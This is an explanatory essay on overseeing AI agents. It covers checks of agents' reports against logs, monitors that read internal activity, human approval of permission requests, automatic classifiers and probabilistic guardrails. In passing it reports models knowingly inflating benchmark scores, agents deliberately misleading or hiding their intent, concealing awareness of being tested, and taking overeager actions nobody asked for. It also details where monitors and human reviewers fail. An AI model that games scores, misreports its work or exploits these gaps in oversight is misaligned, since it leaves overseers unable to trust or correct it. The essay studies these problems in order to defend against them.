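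The transcripts from Epoch AI's experiment show that both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye still leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A private plan is also only text produced by a model, so it can be as incomplete as any other stated reason.

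### How to tell the causes apart

A single mismatch rarely reveals its cause. Repeating the task with one thing changed is more informative.

| Possible cause | What the records would tend to show | What to change in a repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New facts | A surprising observation just before the change of plan | Remove the observation |
| Poor self-prediction | Mismatches even where nothing depends on the statement | Ask other models to predict the same action |
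| Rewarded statements | Errors that make the work look better | Retrain with graders who can see the logs |
| Deliberate misleading | The real plan in private notes before the announcement | Remove whatever the system gains by misleading |

Suppose the agent switches off the chiller in 18 of 20 runs when it reads a message that customers need their results by noon, and in 1 of 20 when the message is missing. The new fact then explains most of the change. If the agent switches off the chiller in 18 of 20 runs with or without the message, the manager should look for another cause.

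Some of these signs overlap. Errors that all favour the system look suspicious, but Blandfort and Pawar found a self-flattering bias in models that had little knowledge of their own behaviour to conceal. Training can also produce a system that misleads on purpose, if planning to mislead was rewarded. In that case, removing what the system gains by misleading might change its behaviour without removing the habit.

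Finding the right information in a network doesn't prove deceit either. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied agents moving around simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated what each agent believed about its surroundings, both by asking it and by reading its internal activity. The relevant information was often present more reliably than the agent's behaviour suggested. An agent can therefore register where a wall is and still walk into it. Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of a failure.

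### Binding the system to its plan

The most direct remedy doesn't require anyone to know the cause. Ordinary software can carry out the approved plan and refuse anything else. In Oota and colleagues' version, the model first chooses one of four kinds of plan, and a program then controls the work accordingly:

- a fixed list of steps
- a list that the model may revise after each step
- a set of subgoals for separate workers
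- several rival plans, all of which the program tries before keeping the best result

Success on the household tasks rose from 48% with an unenforced plan to 92%, and on software repair from 36% to 44%. In these tests, holding an agent to a structure made it more useful as well as more predictable. Trying rival plans worked best on the household tasks, but it is harmless only in a simulation. In a real building, the manager would have to approve every plan the program was going to try. A list that the model can revise guarantees only that the agent follows its latest plan, which may no longer be the one the manager approved.

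A strict version would send every revision to the plan back for approval. If each step of a ten-step plan has a 5% chance of revealing a fact that requires a change, about 40% of plans will need at least one more approval. The program must also limit what each step can change, for example with the list of permitted settings described earlier. Otherwise "update alarm settings" would still allow the system to delete the phone number.

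*SPA* (2026) describes a design in which the planner can access what kind of information each item holds, but not the contents, so an instruction hidden in an email can't rewrite the plan. The drawback is that the planner also can't use helpful information in the contents, such as a clause in the insurance contract.

A looser approach is to correct the agent while it works. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) adds an adviser that intervenes during software repair. Agents then kept more closely to their prescribed plan, mainly because they skipped fewer phases and did them in the right order. That makes for better repairs, but for safety it matters more that agents take fewer actions outside the plan, which was not the main source of the improvement.

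### Checking statements against the log

Where software can't enforce a plan, it can at least compare the agent's statements with a record of its actions. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this. It uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim in a report, find the relevant part of the record and judge whether the record supports the claim. They tested it on 419 real reports, using human judgements as the standard.

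FaithDetector scored 93% on macro-F1, which weights accurate and inaccurate reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it could search the same records but was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Much of the gain therefore came from telling the model what kinds of misstatement to look for.

A detector that caught 90% of unfaithful reports and wrongly flagged 5% of accurate ones would get about this score. Out of 1,000 reports like those in the study, it would miss 37 unfaithful ones and raise 31 false alarms. That is good enough for deciding which reports a programmer should check first, but less reassuring if one of the 37 missed reports contains a false claim that a backup exists.

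The method needs a log that the agent can't alter, and it can only check claims about what the log records. A log can show that the agent ran a test before reporting success, but not that the test covers the fault the user cares about. Checking a preview also requires comparing it with each command as the command arrives.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If a system's announcement conceals its real plan, the log will contain no sign of the deception until the system acts. To detect it earlier, researchers try to read the network's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers.

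Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns activations, the numbers a model computes internally, into a description in ordinary words, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy does this badly, so training favours informative descriptions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they corroborated the findings with other methods.

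Such a tool might show that the energy agent was representing the loss of the night alarm while it wrote "update alarm settings to match". The manager could then ask about the alarm before approving. But the tool is trained to write descriptions from which the numbers can be rebuilt. It isn't directly rewarded for writing true ones, so a fluent description may contain mistakes.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), by Wang, He and colleagues, applies a related approach to written reasoning. It tracks how ideas emerge and pass through the network's layers as the model writes, and trains a classifier to recognise where the reasoning stops being faithful. The method tests a model's stated reasons rather than its plans, but a sudden divergence could help a reviewer decide which part of a preview to question.

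Lindsey's account, published on 3 December 2026, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into such methods and less into fully explaining how networks work. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and people investigating recent incidents have needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity directly.

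If deliberate deception is rare, even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose one announcement in 1,000 is deliberately false, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. Among 100,000 announcements, it would catch 90 of the 100 false ones and raise 1,998 false alarms. About 4% of its alarms would be real, and someone would have to investigate all 2,088 to find the 90 false announcements.

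## Whether reviewers stop bad actions

Even if an agent truthfully announces every action, somebody has to refuse the harmful ones. The earlier calculation assumed that reviewers refuse half of the actions that they could have recognized as harmful. In two experiments from 2026, people refused 14% and 60% of the unwanted actions that researchers had planted among ordinary ones.

### One request, from display to decision

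Suppose the energy agent asks the facilities manager for permission to run a command that turns off "unit 2", the standby chiller. The manager will refuse only if the request appears on their screen, they read it, and it reminds them of the insurance contract. They also have to be willing to overrule an agent that has been right for months.

Reviewers never see many of the requests for permission that an agent would otherwise make. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the agent had automatic approval. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to an accident, because people don't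 file a report when nothing goes wrong.

A request that reaches a reviewer may be one of hundreds. Someone who handles 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default (some people gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. But most said they pay more attention to risky requests, with 77% looking harder at those to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

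Careful reading doesn't help if the request leaves out information the reviewer needs. The file reports include 31 cases of uninformative requests, which typically showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A manager who doesn't know that unit 2 is the standby chiller can read "set unit 2 to off" carefully and still approve it. Designers have some control over this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists six choices they make, including how much information to show, whether to ask about a whole plan or a single command, and whether the user can reply with changes instead of just yes or no.

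*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, found that those who look at diffs, which show line by line what a change would alter, are less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review. Diffs may help them, or careful people may be more likely to look at diffs. But care with code doesn't reliably extend to commands, which can delete a file or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

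People also watch an AI less closely as it succeeds more often. Anthropic reported in its study of agent autonomy that, inside the company, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Much of this added trust was probably deserved, but a good record is weak evidence about rare harmful actions.

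Knowing about accidents doesn't seem to make people more careful either. In the developer survey, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The survey doesn't show why, but people who give agents more to do may both see more go wrong and have more requests to review.

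Finally, reviewers may lose the skills they need. Evidence from other kinds of automation suggests this, but the evidence for coding agents is still thin. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students using coding agents did better on their first tasks but understood the code less well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites another in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. Researchers would have to test the same people months apart to find out whether reviewers get worse at catching harmful actions. Half of the surveyed developers sometimes work without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, which may slow any loss.

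### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click by reflex, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. If 10 requests in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, only 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approved everything without looking.

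Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when they have something to disagree with. But people can reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently, so the difference between the rejection rates for plans and commands doesn't show how many commands they should have refused.

To measure carelessness, a researcher needs to plant some requests that a good reviewer would certainly refuse. Careless reviewers approve these about as often as ordinary requests. The researcher has to compare the two rates because someone who refused one request in ten at random would stop 10% of the harmful ones without reading anything. Other bad signs would be approving requests faster than anyone could read them, or catching fewer planted requests late in a session than at the start.

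### Experiments with planted actions

Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

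Anthropic's automatic classifier, the program that now checks actions by default in Claude Code, blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so having a tester also check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it missed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same ones.

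The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than most users do. People probably do better when their own files are at risk, but the experiment can't show how much better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

A second experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), covered everyday tasks instead of programming. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

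One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They refused the seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time but allowed the actions that the tasks required 94.1% of the time, so they were clearly telling the two apart. They also judged the seven differently from one another, with 88% approving the assistant's call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% approving its public post saying that the user was travelling. Many people would welcome the phone call, so some approvals of unrequested actions were not mistakes.

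The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the gap between 14% and 60%. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, made only 18 decisions, and saw an unrequested action every two or three requests. Anthropic's testers read technical commands and saw one dangerous command per session, which is closer to how often a real reviewer would see one.

Another of Yan's groups set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The share of unrequested activity they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that had to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. They felt as much in control as the other participants. Yan recruited part of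 this group later instead of assigning everyone at random, so the size of the difference is less certain than it looks.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion because a machine made it, could explain why Anthropic's testers approved the commands, but so could being tired, not understanding the commands or not caring. A proper test for automation bias would show the same command to two groups and tell only one of them that an AI had proposed it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites an experiment that is a little closer to this test, in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

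People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it, but they seem to do this more often to correct or redirect its work than to prevent harm. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, and Anthropic argues that good oversight depends on being able to step in when it matters, rather than on approving every action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists. In the developer survey, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

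### Sending fewer requests to a person

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer reads a fifth of the requests, which include 2 of the harmful ones on average, and spots 60% of those. The reviewer therefore stops an average of 1.2 harmful actions a day.

Suppose a program first picks out the 100 most suspicious requests, and 9 of these are harmful. The reviewer reads all 100, still spots 60% of the harmful ones, and stops 5.4. They have almost five minutes for each request instead of 14 seconds, so they might well spot more than 60%.

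| Arrangement | Requests a person reads | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, reviewer spots 60% | 2,000 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Filter, reviewer spots 60% | 100 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Filter, reviewer spots 13.6% | 100 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Filter blocks all 100 itself | 0 | 9 | 91 |

The table assumes that the reviewer never refuses a harmless action. In the third row, the reviewer is no better than Anthropic's testers, and the filter and reviewer together do no better than an attentive reviewer without a filter. In the last row, nobody reviews any actions, and the system stops more harm than in any other arrangement but also blocks 91 harmless actions a day. Once a good filter has flagged actions, a reviewer helps mainly by letting the harmless ones through.

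Even a careful reviewer can't stop the tenth harmful action, because the filter never shows it to them. A shorter list also doesn't guarantee closer attention. A third group in Yan's experiment saw only ten of the 18 requests, because a model had approved the rest. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, but this group refused 53.9% of them, slightly fewer than the people who saw everything. The difference is small enough to be chance, and 18 requests were probably too few to tire anyone.

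*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a similar arrangement in Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex can work freely inside a sandbox but needs permission for anything outside it. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 720 needed permission. A second AI reviewed these, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials. After the other three it stopped and asked the user, so a person had to deal with 3 requests instead of 720.

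The snapshot doesn't show whether any of the 713 approved actions were harmful. In tests with invented cases, the AI reviewer denied 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests. That suggests it rarely interrupts work, but a high approval rate shows little about how well a reviewer, human or AI, catches harmful actions.

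In this system, the sandbox does most of the filtering. OpenAI's user guide *Auto-review* advises adjusting the sandbox if it sends too many routine actions for review, rather than teaching the reviewer to keep approving them. It recommends narrow exceptions, such as allowing one command for running tests.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which a person approved the actions, and in 2.4% of those with the automatic classifier. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, and a model graded the harm, so the comparison is only suggestive. Anthropic still advises people to review changes to high-stakes systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured how people review one request among dozens, not a single change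 that they know could do serious damage.

### Scientist AI as a reviewer

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI, their predictor without goals, to check another system's actions. For each proposed action, Scientist AI would work out what the safety rule might mean, estimate the probability that the action breaks the rule, and block the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Suppose the rule for the energy agent is "Do nothing that makes the building less safe." The rule might cover only people, or also equipment, or also the company's insurance. The next table gives each reading an invented plausibility weight, and each action an invented probability of breaking the rule under that reading.

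| Reading of the rule | Weight | Switch off the standby chiller | Move computing jobs to the night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect people | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Protect people and equipment | 30% | 40% | 2% |
| Protect people, equipment and insurance | 20% | 90% | 25% |
| Weighted average | | 31% | 6% |

The average risk from the chiller plan is 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 31%. With a threshold of 20%, the guardrail blocks the chiller plan and allows the computing jobs. A system that used only the most likely reading would put the chiller plan's risk at 2% and allow it. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to average over rival theories about the world in the same way. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the predictor should report the uncertainty instead of picking a theory.

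They also describe a stricter test for guardrails, the probability that an action violates *at least one* plausible reading of the rule. That probability is at least as high as the highest figure in the column, so at least 90% for the chiller and 25% for the computing jobs. The guardrail would then block both, and the company would lose $11,000 a month in savings over a reading that is probably wrong. The stricter test makes more sense when the worst reading involves deaths than when it involves an insurance claim.

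Both tests depend on someone or something thinking of the right readings. Without the insurance reading in the table, the remaining weights would be 62.5% and 37.5%, and the chiller's average would fall to 16%, below the threshold.

### What the threshold costs

A threshold can be worked out from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If the guardrail allows an action with probability p of harm, the expected loss is p × H, where H is the cost of the harm. If it blocks the action, the expected loss is (1 − p) × B, where B is the cost of blocking a harmless action. Blocking is better when

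p > B / (B + H)

If switching off the chiller saves $14,000 and a breach would cost $50,000, the threshold is 14/64, or about 22%. For a routine action where a needless block costs $50 and harm would cost $10,000, the threshold is about 0.5%. If the harm would cost $1 million instead, the threshold falls to about one in 20,000, and the guardrail works only if the predictor can distinguish between such small probabilities.

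Anthropic's classifier illustrates the trade-off. Its first stage is quick and deliberately cautious, blocking 8.5% of harmless actions and missing 6.6% of overeager ones. A second stage rechecks the actions the first flags, which cuts the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the share of overeager actions missed to 17%.

With 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, the first stage alone would block 849 harmless actions and stop 9.3 harmful ones. Both stages together would block 40 harmless actions and stop 8.3 harmful ones. If each needless block costs $50, using the first stage alone costs about $40,000 a day more and stops about one more harmful action, so it is worth using only if a harmful action costs more than about $39,000. These figures assume that the two stages together miss 17% of harmful actions, but that rate comes from just 52 real actions, and the true rate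 could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. A needless block may also cost much less than $50, since Claude can usually find another way to do the job.

Nobody has yet tested a full Scientist AI as a guardrail, but *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested the idea in a small simulation in which a bad choice could kill the agent. A guardrail that averaged over theories prevented every death at a low risk threshold, but the agent died often at higher ones. At a threshold of 10%, even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many deaths, because small risks add up. An agent that takes 20 actions, each with a 9% chance of harm, has an 85% chance of causing harm at least once. The researchers also tried a more cautious estimate of the risk, which tended to exaggerate the danger and would therefore block more harmless actions.

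Blocking an action is also safe only if doing nothing is safe. The later design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore allows a block to trigger a safe fallback. The energy agent would need such a fallback if the guardrail stopped it halfway through switching from one chiller to another, when both might be off.

### Agents that hide their goals

A guardrail that checks actions one at a time will have the most difficulty with an agent that hides its intent. Bengio and colleagues consider their guardrail a valuable extra defence, but say more research is needed to find out whether it could guarantee safety against such an agent. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require limits on how the agent itself is built, and suggest starting with an agent made from Scientist AI. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's reviewer doesn't protect against a model that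 strategically hides its intent, and that other kinds of monitoring have to deal with that risk.

Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail as capable as the agent. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that anyone who had such a guardrail would have little reason to use the untrusted agent. For a company that is free to choose, this is a good argument for using the predictor without the agent. But Bengio and colleagues proposed the guardrail because they expect some companies to build agents anyway.
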